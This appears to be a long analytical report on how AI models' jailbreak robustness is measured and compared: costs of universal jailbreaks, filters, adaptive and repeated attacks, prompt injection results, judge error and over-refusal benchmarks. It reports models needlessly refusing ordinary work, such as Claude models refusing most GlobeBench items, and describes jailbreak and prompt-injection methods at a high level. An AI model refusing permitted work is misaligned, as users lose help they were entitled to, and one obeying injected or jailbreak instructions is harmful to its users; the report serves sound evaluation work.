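| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | none found, estimate above $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | none found, estimate above $14,000 |

The reasoning settings did not cause this split. Grok and Gemini ran at their highest reasoning level throughout, while Fable 5 and Sol ran at a medium level in the first stage, which should have made them easier to break. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, the previous models from the vendors of Fable 5 and Sol, also yielded no universal jailbreaks.

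The $58 is the average amount spent on testing per universal jailbreak found. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* says it was enough for an attack that drew harmful information from Grok "across every domain we tested", but the technical report does not support that. The report counts an attack even if it passes in only one domain, and random search found no universal jailbreak for Grok in biology.

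An appendix to the technical report calculates the cost in a second way. It imagines a thrifty attacker who tries each attack on eight requests, confirms the promising ones on about 100, and stops at the first that proves reliable. It also discounts near-duplicates, since ten versions of one trick expose only one weakness. In outline:

*cost ≈ price per attempt × attacks tried before one works × attempts per attack*

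By this formula, a universal jailbreak costs $102 to $206 for Grok 4.5 and $307 to $581 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, depending on the domain (excluding biology). The order of the vendors stays the same, and it did so under every change the team made to its assumptions. The order of the domains is less robust. FAR.AI's launch post names cyber as Grok's weakest domain, at $24, but in the appendix cyber is the most expensive of Grok's four domains and chemical is the cheapest.

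### How finding nothing becomes $14,000

When a search finds no universal jailbreak, an average cost would require dividing by zero. Timm and colleagues use a statistical shortcut called the rule of three instead. Suppose a share *p* of all possible attacks works. The chance that 1,000 random attacks all fail is then

*(1 − p)^1000*

which equals 5% when *p* is about 0.003, or three in 1,000. If the true share were any higher, the search would very probably have found something. An attacker who draws attacks at random should therefore expect to try at least 333 on average before one works. FAR.AI multiplies the length of this search by the cost of testing and arrives at $14,200.

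FAR.AI says it is 95% confident that an attacker would have to spend at least that much, but the calculation doesn't support so strong a claim. The figure is an average over many searches, so some attackers would spend less. If three attacks in 1,000 worked, about one attacker in four would find one that works within the first 100 tries, for less than a third of the money.

The figure also doesn't show which of the two leaders, Fable 5 and Sol, is harder to attack. It is $14,200 for both in every domain, and for Grok and Gemini in biology, because it reflects how long FAR.AI searched. The real cost of such an attack could be ten times higher for one leader than for the other, or the toolkit may not contain one.

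FAR.AI's claim of a "more than a hundredfold" spread also depends on the attacker. The appendix includes a careless attacker who skips the quick check and tests every attack in full. For this attacker, a universal jailbreak in cyber costs $6,200 on Gemini, and the $14,200 minimum for Fable 5 and Sol is only a little more than twice that.

### What an expert adds

One experienced tester built the 500 expert-guided attacks from the same 67 techniques, keeping those that tend to work. The table understates the effect because this pool was half the size of the random one. The share of attacks that were universal jailbreaks rose from 6.3% in the random pool to 77% in the expert-guided pool against Grok, and from 1.8% to 46% against Gemini.

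Expertise also narrowed the gap between Grok and Gemini. Random search found 3.5 times as many universal jailbreaks for Grok as for Gemini, but for the expert the ratio was 1.7. The expert mostly exploited the same weaknesses more efficiently. The ten combinations of these two models and the five domains had nearly the same order of success rates under random and expert attacks (rank correlation 0.93, where 1 means an identical order).

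In the podcast, Gleave says that people are still better than automated search at seeing which combinations will carry over between domains. That fits the data, in which expert-guided jailbreaks more often worked in three or more domains. Against Fable 5 and Sol, however, the expert did no better than chance.

### Filters and the exception of biology

Part of the difference between vendors comes from filters outside the model. Timm and colleagues recorded how often each vendor's API blocked a plain harmful request before the model wrote anything. The table averages their results for the technical and the openly malicious requests.

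| Domain | Anthropic (Fable 5) | OpenAI (GPT-5.6 Sol) | Google (Gemini 3.1 Pro) | SpaceXAI (Grok 4.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological | 100% | 90% | 99% | 82% |
| Chemical | 100% | 1% | 1% | 39% |
| Radiological and nuclear | 100% | 11% | 0% | 6% |
| Explosives | 100% | 8% | 0% | 0% |
| Cyber | 100% | 88% | 0% | 0% |

All four vendors blocked most biological requests, and biology is the only domain where random search found no universal jailbreak for any of them. Google and SpaceXAI evidently know how to build filters for biology but had not extended them to most other domains. Gleave's explanation is that companies started with biology because their voluntary commitments focused on it, and safeguards take about a year to mature. He also thinks the line between dangerous and legitimate questions is clearer in biology than in chemistry, where manufacturing knowledge has many ordinary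 uses.

OpenAI's API blocked almost no chemical requests, yet testers found no universal jailbreak for Sol there, so refusal training or a later filter must have stopped the attacks. For Fable 5, the 100% figures don't show how much of the result is due to the model itself. A test like Cisco's might have shown the model to be much weaker, or just as strong.

### Where the two studies disagree

Both studies put Anthropic and OpenAI ahead of Google and xAI. Another security company, F5, also ranked Claude Fable 5 first and Grok 4.5 last on its August leaderboard, according to *Capability is closing the open-closed gap, security is not* (2026).

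The Cisco and FAR.AI tests differ on the order within each pair. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.4 were 13 points apart in Cisco's conversations, while FAR.AI found nothing against either vendor. FAR.AI put Grok last by a wide margin. In Cisco's test, Grok came last only with reasoning off. With reasoning on, which is closer to FAR.AI's settings, it easily beat Gemini 3 Pro.

The two studies tested different releases, which could account for this. Between them, Google moved from Gemini 3 Pro to 3.1 Pro and OpenAI from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.6 Sol, and Cisco tested a fast, light version of Grok rather than a flagship. The studies also covered different topics. FAR.AI tested only weapons and cyberattacks, where vendors have concentrated their defences, while Cisco's prompts also included hate speech and profanity.

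Conley and Chang conclude that no model is secure, while FAR.AI found two that withstood every attack it tried. Both can be right, because an attack that works on one request in ten raises Cisco's attack success rate without being a universal jailbreak.

Neither study shows how well persistent attacks work when they include images. Conley and Chang describe no image inputs, and Timm and colleagues give no separate results for their image-based techniques, so the leaderboard can't confirm or overturn the image-and-text rankings.

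### Attackers who adapt to the model

FAR.AI used only fixed attacks, with even the follow-up messages scripted, so it did not test the most persistent attackers. These attackers adapt, revising the prompt after each reply and trying again, which would have been too expensive to test across hundreds of requests and 1,500 variants. Timm and colleagues acknowledge that adaptive attacks can be especially effective against the best-defended models, where fixed attacks stop making progress. The two scores of zero are therefore the results most likely to change under adaptive attacks.

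People who attack adaptively generally succeed. Davies, in *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on testing at the UK AI Security Institute, reports that his team could break every frontier model it examined, though the effort varied greatly. Getting help with biological misuse took about five hours, compared with ten minutes for other harmful content. For some models, the time needed rose from ten minutes to seven hours within six months. Gleave estimates that a determined expert would need weeks to break OpenAI's or Anthropic's models, and hours to break models that anyone can download.

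The US Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal matters for Congress, tried a covert version in spring 2026. Its testers got feasible attack plans from ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok in under 12 hours each, according to Bot Mutiny's *GAO Says ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok Each Produced Feasible Attack Plans* (2026). These results can't be used to rank the four, because the office anonymised them and gave two platforms one scenario and the other two a different one. They are also compatible with FAR.AI's zeros, because the office needed one plan from each platform rather than a universal jailbreak, and tested the platforms before FAR.AI did.

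FAR.AI plans to test each major new release, but on 11 November its launch post still showed the July results. For newer models, the closest substitute is Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which combines single-turn and multi-turn jailbreaks and reports the chance that one attempt succeeds. For requests about chemical weapons, the chance was 1.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra, 2.3% for GPT-6.2 Sol and 5.7% for Gemini 4 Neon. For biological weapons, it was 2.9%, 3.3% and 6.2%. OpenAI's models were again harder to jailbreak, but Neon is a mid-tier model and Gray Swan has worked for OpenAI.

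Astra remains safer than Neon against an attacker who keeps trying, but its relative advantage shrinks as small success rates per attempt add up. If every attempt were independent, the success rates for chemical requests would give an attacker at least one success in ten attempts 13% of the time against Astra and 44% against Neon. After 100 attempts, the figures would be 76% and nearly 100%. These figures are too high for someone who repeats one approach, because a model that has refused a request for good reason will often refuse it again.

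Attackers differ in skill as well as patience. In a public contest that Gray Swan ran from 16 to 27 November, 4,508 people made 5.7 million attempts, of which 2.8% succeeded. Only 1,179 people, about a quarter, broke any model. The success rate per attempt ranged from 0.3% against OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% against Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL.

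## Does a low attack success rate mean a safer model or one that refuses more?

A low attack success rate (ASR) can mean that a model is safer or that it refuses more, and the ASR alone can't show which. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 in July 2026, but the same model refused 80% of the items in *GlobeBench* (2026), an October benchmark of how well models perform the ordinary task of simulating text-based environments such as games and code. All 3,696 refusals by providers in that benchmark came from four Claude models.

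The attack success rate (ASR) counts refusals and harmless answers to harmful requests the same way, and it doesn't measure how often a model wrongly refuses harmless requests. A vendor can therefore lower its ASR by making the model better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones, or by making it refuse more requests of every kind.

### A strict system and a permissive one

Suppose a strict system gives harmful answers to 5% of harmful requests and refuses 40% of harmless ones. A permissive system gives harmful answers to 12% and refuses 3%. By ASR, the strict system wins. Which one is better in use depends on how common harmful requests are and on how much worse a harmful answer is than a needless refusal:

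*cost = harmful share × harmful-answer rate × weight + harmless share × needless-refusal rate*

The table applies the two systems' rates to 10,000 requests. Its last column shows how many needless refusals the strict system adds for each harmful answer it avoids.

| Harmful share of requests | Harmful answers, strict / permissive | Needless refusals, strict / permissive | Extra refusals per harmful answer avoided |
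|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 250 / 600 | 2,000 / 150 | 5 |
| 10% | 50 / 120 | 3,600 / 270 | 48 |
| 1% | 5 / 12 | 3,960 / 297 | 523 |

If 1% of requests are harmful, the strict system is the better choice only if one harmful answer is at least as bad as 523 needless refusals. Many people would accept that many refusals to prevent one answer that gives detailed help with a biological weapon, but few would accept them to prevent an insult. A jailbreak test contains only harmful requests, so it doesn't measure needless refusals, and the strict system scores better however bad we consider them.

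The strict system isn't even better at recognising harm. Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *A Blank Image Moves the Refusal Threshold of Vision-Language Models*, use two measures from signal detection theory to separate a model's judgement from its caution. If *H* is the share of harmful requests a model refuses, *F* is the share of harmless ones it refuses, and *z* converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve, then

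*separation = z(H) − z(F)*

*threshold = −½ × (z(H) + z(F))*

A system with a higher separation is better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones, while one with a lower threshold refuses more of both. If the two hypothetical systems refuse every harmful request that they don't answer harmfully, the strict one has a separation of 1.9 and the permissive one 3.1. Under this statistical model, if a vendor relaxed the strict system until it refused only 3% of harmless requests, the system would refuse only about half of the harmful ones.

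### How vendors moved along the trade-off

Two benchmarks that first appeared in 2024 measured how often commercial models answer harmful requests and how often they refuse harmless ones. For *OR-Bench*, Cui, Chiang and colleagues (2025) had an AI model rewrite harmful requests into harmless ones that still sounded risky, then kept those that a majority of three other models judged safe. They tested 32 models on a hard subset of these requests and on about 600 harmful ones. Models that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones (rank correlation 0.89).

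*SORRY-Bench* (Xie, Qi and colleagues, 2024) gave 56 models 440 unsafe instructions, ten on each of 44 topics, and counted how often each model fulfilled them. Between releases, this rate changed in opposite directions for Google's and Meta's models. In the table, the harmless requests come from OR-Bench and the unsafe ones from SORRY-Bench.

| Change of release | Harmless requests refused | Unsafe requests fulfilled |
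|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.0 Pro to Gemini 1.5 Pro | 9.7% to 88.0% | 33% to 7% |
| Llama 2 70B to Llama 3 70B | 96.0% to 37.7% | 12% to 35% |

Much of the change in Google's and Meta's models looks like a move along the same trade-off when both columns are considered. The last column alone would give the impression that Google had made its models much safer and that Meta had made its models worse.

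Like Meta, OpenAI reduced refusals of harmless requests. The March 2023 release of GPT-3.5 Turbo refused 57.4% of them and the January 2024 release refused 12.7%, but the later release refused only 62% of the harmful requests. Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus refused 91.0% of the harmless requests, and its successor, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, refused 43.8%.

These rates are much higher than ordinary users would have seen, because Cui and colleagues built the hard subset from requests that at least three leading models had refused. The models also disagreed about which requests were harmless. Gemini 1.5 Pro was one of the three models that voted on which requests were safe, and it refused 88% of the requests in the hard subset.

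Vendors also disagree about what is unsafe. Xie and colleagues tested 44 topics, including legal advice and advice on adult content. Gemini 1.5 Flash always refused to give legal advice, but most other models gave it. Gemini and Claude models refused nearly all requests for advice on adult content, while GPT-4o mostly answered them, in line with rules that OpenAI had published in May 2024. A higher fulfilment rate on such topics shows a different policy rather than a weaker safeguard.

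### Harmless requests with pictures

Models can also refuse because of what an image contains. In *DUAL-Bench*, Ren, Nakov and Naseem (2025) asked 18 models to describe pictures of written text. When the text was harmless, almost all the models complied almost every time. When it was a harmful instruction, GPT-4.1 refused 70.4% of the time, Gemini 2.5 Pro 13.9% and GPT-5 2.8%, although describing the picture did not require following the instruction.

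GPT-5's low figure isn't a clear success either. Ren and colleagues wanted models to describe the picture, warn about the instruction and avoid repeating its dangerous details. GPT-5 did all three in only 2.2% of cases, and the best model, GPT-5 Nano, in 12.9%. The study's refusal rate seems to include these ideal replies, since its human baseline scores 100% on both measures. If so, ideal replies made up most of GPT-5 Nano's 14.5% refusal rate.

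A small test in *Structured Visual Narratives Undermine Safety Alignment in Multimodal Large Language Models* (Tan, Hu and Lee, 2026) suggests that GPT models did not lead the image-and-text comparisons simply by refusing more. The test used 100 harmless requests on sensitive topics, sent as plain text and in three versions with the text inside an image. GPT-5.1 refused 9% as text and 7% to 8% in images. Gemini 3 Pro Preview refused 18% as text and 14% to 17% in images. With 100 requests, the gap between the two could be due to chance, but GPT-5.1 refused less often in all four versions. For the older Gemini 2.5 Flash, putting the text in an image raised refusals from 14% to between 29% and 36%.

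*CSR-Bench* (Liu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) scored 16 models on both errors, using picture-and-text pairs that a model can only understand by combining the two. The table's first score is the share of harmful pairs the model handled safely, and the second is the share of 296 harmless pairs it answered normally.

| Model | Handled harmful pairs safely | Answered harmless pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 70.3% | 63.1% |
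| Gemini 3 Pro | 66.6% | 93.4% |
| Doubao Seed 1.6 | 62.2% | 87.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 54.9% | 84.5% |
| Ovis2.5-9B | 36.2% | 90.0% |

A ranking by safety alone puts Qwen3-VL-8B, a small open model, ahead of Gemini 3 Pro by less than four points. But Qwen failed to answer more than a third of the harmless pairs, while Gemini failed on fewer than 7%.

Across all 16 models, scores on safety and on harmless pairs are almost unrelated, with a rank correlation of −0.04, although Liu and colleagues see a clear trade-off in these results. The trade-off appears in models at the extremes, such as Qwen3-VL-8B and Ovis2.5-9B, but Gemini 3 Pro came second on safety and first on harmless pairs. So a vendor can reduce one kind of error without increasing the other.

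A blank image can change how often a model refuses. Zhang and colleagues attached a plain white picture to harmless and harmful requests from OR-Bench and tested 17 open models, some with reasoning both on and off, giving 22 settings. The picture made models clearly stricter in ten settings and clearly looser in seven. It raised Qwen3-VL-2B's refusal rate on harmless requests from 40.0% to 74.1%, and lowered the refusal rate of one version of LLaVA-1.5 on harmful requests from 61.8% to 29.3%. In all 14 settings where refusals clearly changed for both kinds of request, both refusal rates rose or fell together, so the picture mainly shifted the models' threshold for refusing.

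Even versions of the same model can shift in opposite directions. The standard Qwen3-VL-8B became stricter, while its reasoning version became less strict. Such shifts can cancel out in an average over many models, which may be why a blank image barely changed the average attack success rate in MMJailBench.

*Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?* (2026) tested ten open models and concluded that refusal depends mainly on the text. Zhang and colleagues call this incorrect, but the two results conflict less than that suggests. The earlier study based its conclusion on requests with plainly harmful intent, and half of its models refused more than 90% of the direct ones regardless of the image. That left little room for an image to raise refusals, while borderline requests leave more. Neither study tested a commercial flagship model, so the size of the image's effect on refusals in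 GPT, Claude, Gemini or Grok is unknown.

### Recent commercial models

The best evidence on newer commercial models comes from text requests. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, May 2026) gave 19 models 141 requests about protein design. Each set of three requests described the same task for a different protein: a harmless human one, one from a dangerous pathogen, and one with recognised potential for misuse. Overall refusal rates ranged from almost zero to about 95%.

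On 15 additional requests with an openly harmful aim, the four vendors were nearly equal. Across five attempts at each request, the four Claude models, GPT-5.5 and Grok 4.20 each refused all 75 times, and Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 72 times. The vendors differed on the requests that a biologist might really make. On those requests, the odds of refusal were about 21 times as high for Claude models as for the others, although with so few models the true figure could be anywhere from 6 to 78.

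Weidener and colleagues measure judgement by subtracting the refusal rate on harmless proteins from the rate on those with potential for misuse. Grok 4.20 had the best score, 0.787, although it ranked seventh by overall refusals. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 65% lower than its predecessors and did not refuse more of the risky requests. The measure assumes that models should refuse those requests, which is debatable because they still have a legitimate research context. Grok's result also covers only biology, the one domain where FAR.AI's random search found no universal jailbreak for the later Grok 4.5.

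A wider test in August produced a different order. Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, screened models on 7,063 benign or controversial prompts from public benchmarks. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 refused the fewest, 354 (5.0%), while GPT-5.6 Sol refused 568 (8.0%) and Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 774 (11.0%).

But Jordan logged blocks by the vendors' filters separately, and Anthropic's input filter stopped another 517 benign prompts before Opus 5 could answer. Including these, Opus 5's total is 871, or 12.3%, which is more than Gemini's unless Google's filters also stopped many prompts. A customer gets no answer whether the model refuses or a filter blocks the prompt, but the count without filter blocks is more useful for judging how well Anthropic trained the model.

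Filters also explain why Claude's refusals vary by subject. *GlobeBench* traces the cybersecurity blocks to Anthropic's classifiers for that field. Claude Fable 5.1 refused 374 of 526 code items but 11 of 334 items about games. Its overall refusal rate was 41%, about half of Fable 5's. The drop doesn't show whether Anthropic made the filter more accurate or just less strict, because the benchmark contains no matching attacks.

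### Training a model to give a safe answer

OpenAI has tried to reduce needless refusals by changing what it rewards in training. Its older method taught models to judge whether a request was harmful and then comply or refuse. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) shows how easily this method fails. OpenAI's o3 fully answered a technical question about igniting a pyrotechnic material but flatly refused a request for the same information in more suspicious words.

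The newer method, which OpenAI first used in GPT-5, judges the answer instead. Training examples first show the model three kinds of reply: a full answer, a general answer without operational detail, and a refusal that suggests alternatives. In the next stage, the model writes answers and a reward model scores each from 0 to 1 for safety (*s*) and helpfulness (*h*). The reward is

*r = h × s*

With invented scores for helpfulness and safety, a flat refusal might earn 0.1 × 1 = 0.1, a safe general overview 0.6 × 1 = 0.6, and a complete but dangerous answer 1 × 0 = 0. This trains the model to help as far as it safely can. A refusal that offers helpful alternatives can also earn a high reward.

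OpenAI tested the method on two small models that differed only in their safety training. Human reviewers rated 90% of the new model's replies safe, compared with 87% of the old one's, and found the new model more helpful in 53% of comparisons and less helpful in 30%. However, automated grading found that the new model gave slightly more unsafe replies to malicious requests about illicit behaviour. Unsafe replies tended to be less serious with the new training. On biological risks, 14.7% of GPT-5's unsafe replies were moderately or highly harmful, compared with 42.7% of o3's, though those two models differ in much more than safety training. OpenAI ran all these tests on its own models.

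This kind of training makes refusal counts harder to interpret, because the same reply can count as a refusal in one study and a useful answer in another. When GPT-5 received the pyrotechnics question, it apologised, declined to give figures, pointed to safety standards and offered to draft a checklist. Jordan's rules count an offer to do a different task as a refusal. On OpenAI's four-point scale, suitable alternatives that advance the user's goal earn a 3 for helpfulness.

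The training may also work less well with pictures. In *DUAL-Bench*, GPT-5 refused less often than GPT-4.1, as the training would lead one to expect, but it mostly described the harmful text without any warning. Those replies were less dangerous than following the instructions would have been, but they weren't the careful partial answers OpenAI was aiming for.

### What vendors mean to refuse

OpenAI's policy on illicit behaviour, as Yuan and colleagues described it in August 2025, is based on "meaningful facilitation", or whether an answer would make harm materially easier. A model may broadly describe how car thieves work but not give usable instructions. If the user states a clear intent to cause harm, the model should refuse even information that the policy would otherwise allow. OpenAI's models should therefore refuse more often on a benchmark of openly malicious requests than on one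 that asks for the same information neutrally.

Anthropic has a similar aim for its model but puts stricter filters around it. According to Yuan and colleagues, the February 2025 system card for Claude 3.7 Sonnet describes a preference for responses that both follow policy and are more helpful. *GlobeBench*, citing Anthropic's own documents, reports that the company's cybersecurity classifiers leave a safety margin and can block harmless work such as general IT administration. Anthropic accepts some needless refusals in that field to stop more attacks.

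The comparisons can't show whether Google and xAI chose their models' balance between refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones, or whether it was a side effect of training. Within one generation, Gemini went from refusing very few of OR-Bench's harmless requests to refusing most of them. Gemini 3 Pro later answered more harmless image-and-text pairs than any other model in CSR-Bench. Grok 4.20 refused every openly harmful biology request and discriminated well among the rest.

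### Does a refusal count as a success?

Some people count every refusal as a success because a user who gets no harmful content can't misuse it, whatever the reason for the refusal. OpenAI's safety scores and most safe rates are based on this reasoning, which suits a buyer whose main worry is a single disastrous answer.

One objection to attack success rate (ASR) as a measure of safety is that refusals hide how a model behaves when it does answer. In the opening section's example, 12 of System A's 30 answers were harmful (40%), compared with 8 of System B's 60 (13%). An attacker who found a way past System A's refusals might get harmful answers far more often than its ASR of 12% suggests. The same problem applies to Claude's high refusal rate in *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (2026), a study of two generations of models.

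Refusals can also leave researchers with too few answers to analyze. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026) offered models choices between a certain outcome and a gamble, but excluded Claude Opus 5.5 from its analysis because the model refused so often. In one task, Opus 5.5 refused 89% of the time when the gamble came first and 1% when the certain outcome came first. Sonnet 5 and Opus 5 never refused. A refusal that depends on the order of two options gives little assurance that the model will refuse the same request if it is worded differently.

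Still, the rate of harm among answered requests is no better as a single measure. If a model refuses all the obvious requests and answers only the most cleverly disguised ones, that rate will be high even though the model causes little harm. Training it to refuse a few requests it used to answer safely would raise the rate further.

Testers could give both sides what they need by reporting a few more counts. For harmful requests, they would count filter blocks, refusals by the model, harmless answers and harmful answers, and grade the harmful answers by severity. For harmless requests on the same topics and in similar wording, they would count blocks, refusals and useful answers. Partial answers need their own count because a simple refusal rate misses them. In *RefusalBench*, half of the 18 frontier models often gave hedged, incomplete help with the riskiest proteins. For multimodal models,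 testers would run both sets of requests with and without an image. A buyer could then calculate either side's preferred rate, or weigh harmful answers against blocked or refused harmless requests based on its own mix of requests.

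## When can two attack success rates be compared?

Two attack success rates (ASRs) can be compared when they estimate the same thing and when measurement errors affect both models about equally. Published rates often fail one of these conditions. The ASR for GPT-5 was 2% in Wang and colleagues' *MMJailBench* and 27% in *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs*, a study by the data company Appen. Both teams sent GPT-5 harmful requests in text and pictures, but they used different thresholds for counting a reply as harmful, which accounts for most of the gap.

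In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues at Microsoft (2026) set out the two conditions and compare safety tests with drug trials. Suppose 65% of patients on a new drug survive for three years, compared with 40% on the old one. The trial covers only the patients who took part, but doctors use it to estimate how future patients will do. If the 65% had been measured after two years and the 40% after three, the comparison would be worthless, however many patients took part. Chouldechova and colleagues argue that AI researchers often make this mistake when they compare attack success rates.

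An ASR also estimates an underlying probability, which depends on what the tester counts as harmful, which kinds of harmful request the prompts represent, and attack conditions such as the number of attempts and the model's settings. Comparing two ASRs requires "conceptual coherence", meaning that the two probabilities are worth comparing, and "measurement validity", meaning that each ASR measures its probability accurately. If a tester defined a harmful reply as one that contains the word "hibiscus", the ASR could be perfectly accurate but would have nothing to do with safety.

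Two testers can test the same model under different conditions. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 5 handled harmful requests better on claude.ai than through the API without a system prompt (standing instructions that a model receives before the user's message). The claude.ai system prompt includes safety instructions, so a tester who compared Opus 5 on claude.ai with a competitor's model through an API without a system prompt would partly be measuring the effect of those instructions.

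### One attempt or several hundred

Despite its name, an ASR often gives the share of goals that the attacker achieved, not the share of attacks that worked. A tester can then raise it by allowing more attempts at each goal. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p* and the attempts are independent, one attempt fails with probability 1 − *p*, and *K* attempts all fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*K*. The chance of at least one success is therefore

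*1 − (1 − p)^K*

An attack that works 1% of the time has about a 10% chance of succeeding at least once in 10 attempts, and a 98% chance in 392.

Chouldechova and colleagues re-examined a comparison by Huang and colleagues, who had reported an ASR of 89% for their own jailbreak and 31% for an established one, both against Llama 2 13B Chat, an open model from Meta. Huang and colleagues' method collected 392 replies to each request and picked the most promising one to judge, while the established method produced a single reply. The 58-point gap may be due only to the larger number of attempts.

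Repeating a request can also draw a harmful reply without a jailbreak. Chouldechova and colleagues took 160 requests from another study and sent each one 50 times, in plain words, to Llama 2 7B Chat, with a setting that makes replies vary a lot. For 83% of the requests, at least one reply was judged harmful. In the original study, the best of 17 jailbreak methods reached 88% with about as many attempts. The two studies used different judges, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but the jailbreak may have added little to what repetition alone achieves.

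Repetition also affected the results of FAR.AI's test of plain requests, which gave each model ten tries per request. Grok 4.5 would probably have answered fewer than 15 of the 360 requests if it had received each only once.

### Claude Opus 4.5 after 1, 10 and 100 attempts

The formula assumes that attempts are independent and that every case is equally hard. Real attacks can depart far from it, as shown by results from a prompt injection test of Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025. In prompt injection, an attacker hides an instruction in something the model reads for its user, such as a web page or an email. The test measures how often the model obeys the attacker, not how well it refuses harmful requests from its user, but repeated attempts raise the attack success rate in both cases.

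The table compares the results, as reported in The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, with two simple models.

| Attempts | Reported ASR | All cases equally hard | 37% of cases never succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 33.6% | 38.2% | 34.1% |
| 100 | 63.0% | 99.2% | 63.0% |

More than a third of the cases had not succeeded after 100 attempts, though almost all would have if they had been equally hard and the attempts independent. The last column shows the rates expected if 37% of the cases never succeed and each attempt on the others has a 7.5% chance of success. These rates closely fit the reported figures, but other mixtures of easy and hard cases would fit too, and some of the remaining cases might succeed after a thousand attempts. In any such mixture, the easy cases succeed early and the hard ones are left, so the rate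 rises more slowly than the formula predicts.

Two models with the same attack success rate (ASR) on a single attempt can have very different rates after many attempts. If one model always answers 20% of harmful requests and never answers the rest, its ASR stays at 20% however many attempts are made. If another has a 20% chance of answering any request on each attempt, its ASR after 49 attempts is practically 100%. Chouldechova and colleagues found a smaller effect of this kind when they changed the settings of a single model, Llama 2. They collected 49 replies to each of 100 requests under each of 49 settings. The share of replies that were harmful stayed near 20% in most settings. But the share of requests with at least one harmful reply rose as the settings made the model's choice of words more random, because more requests then had a small chance of success.

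News reports have also attributed the Opus 4.5 figures to the wrong test. VentureBeat described them as results "in coding environments", but the figures for 1, 10 and 100 attempts come from Gray Swan's Agent Red Teaming benchmark, which covers models that use tools. Anthropic reports the coding tests separately in the model's system card. With extended thinking, which lets the model reason at length before it acts, the ASR in coding was 0.3% after one attempt and 10.0% after 200. The card has two charts for the Gray Swan benchmark, one for hidden instructions alone and one that also includes jailbreaks and direct attempts to override the model's instructions. Neither news report specifies which chart it used.

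VentureBeat also put the 4.7% in a table for corporate buyers, as a single-attempt success rate in coding, next to 89% for GPT-5 and 5% for OpenAI's older o1. The 89% comes from outside firms that tested GPT-5 before OpenAI patched it, and the 5% is a rate for malicious code from separate tests of o1. The article warns that such figures don't measure the same thing, but a buyer who read only the table would think Claude was almost 20 times as safe as GPT-5.

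### When a judge makes different mistakes on different models

Even if two tests use the same prompts, attempts and definition of harm, a judge can still distort the result. Let α be the true share of replies that are harmful. The judge's true positive rate (TPR) is the share of harmful replies that it correctly flags, and its false positive rate (FPR) is the share of harmless replies that it wrongly flags. The measured rate contains both kinds of flagged reply, so on average

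*measured ASR = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)*

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two systems are equally unsafe and the judge is equally accurate on both, yet the measured rates are 14 points apart. These error rates reproduce their result:

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Truly harmful replies (α) | 50% | 50% |
| Harmful replies flagged (TPR) | 76% | 90% |
| Harmless replies flagged (FPR) | 16% | 30% |
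| Judge's accuracy | 80% | 80% |
| Measured ASR | 46% | 60% |

If half of each system's replies are harmful, and the judge flags 76% of System A's harmful replies and 16% of its harmless ones, System A's measured attack success rate is 0.76 × 0.5 + 0.16 × 0.5 = 0.46, or 46%. The judge is stricter with System B, flagging 90% of its harmful replies and 30% of its harmless ones, so System B's measured rate is 0.90 × 0.5 + 0.30 × 0.5 = 0.60, or 60%. The judge's overall accuracy doesn't reveal this difference because it is 80% for both systems.

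There is evidence that judges treat models differently. One group of researchers found that their judges often mistook Claude 2.1's distinctive safe replies for harmful ones, which rarely happened with other models. Others have shown that AI judges can favour their own output. Judges' errors can also vary by jailbreak, because some jailbreaks lead a model to produce confused text that a judge mistakes for compliance. Chouldechova and colleagues therefore want testers to publish the judge's error rates separately for each model and each jailbreak, but few do.

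An imperfect judge does less damage if it has the same error rates on both models. In that case,

*measured gap = (TPR − FPR) × true gap*

and the order stays the same as long as the judge flags harmful replies more often than harmless ones. If FAR.AI's judge missed 23.6% of jailbroken replies and wrongly flagged 2.3% of the others on every model, it would shrink each gap by about a quarter without changing the order.

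False alarms matter most for the safest models. With FAR.AI's judge, a model that gave harmful replies 1% of the time would have a measured ASR of 3.0%, and three quarters of the flagged replies would be harmless. A ranking of models with very low ASRs can therefore depend more on how often the judge wrongly flags each model's harmless replies than on how often the models give harmful ones. FAR.AI reduces this problem by counting only universal jailbreaks, because scattered false alarms would hardly ever make an attack look universal.

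### Why GPT-5 scored 2% in one study and 27% in another

Both studies of GPT-5 used a harm scale from 1 to 5. Wang and colleagues counted a reply as a successful attack if it scored 4 or 5. For seven of Appen's eight models, including GPT-5, the published attack success rates match the share of ratings of 2 or more, so a reply that a rater considered "mildly harmful" counted as a success. Appen's guidelines describe that level as "minor, negligible impact".

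Appen also published the full distribution of ratings, so readers can recalculate the rates with stricter cut-offs. Pixtral Large, in the last column, is a model from the French company Mistral.

| Ratings counted as harmful | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Pixtral Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 or more (mildly harmful) | 26.6% | 19.1% | 54.9% |
| 3 or more (moderately harmful) | 12.7% | 8.2% | 43.4% |
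| 4 or more (very harmful) | 5.5% | 4.4% | 29.2% |

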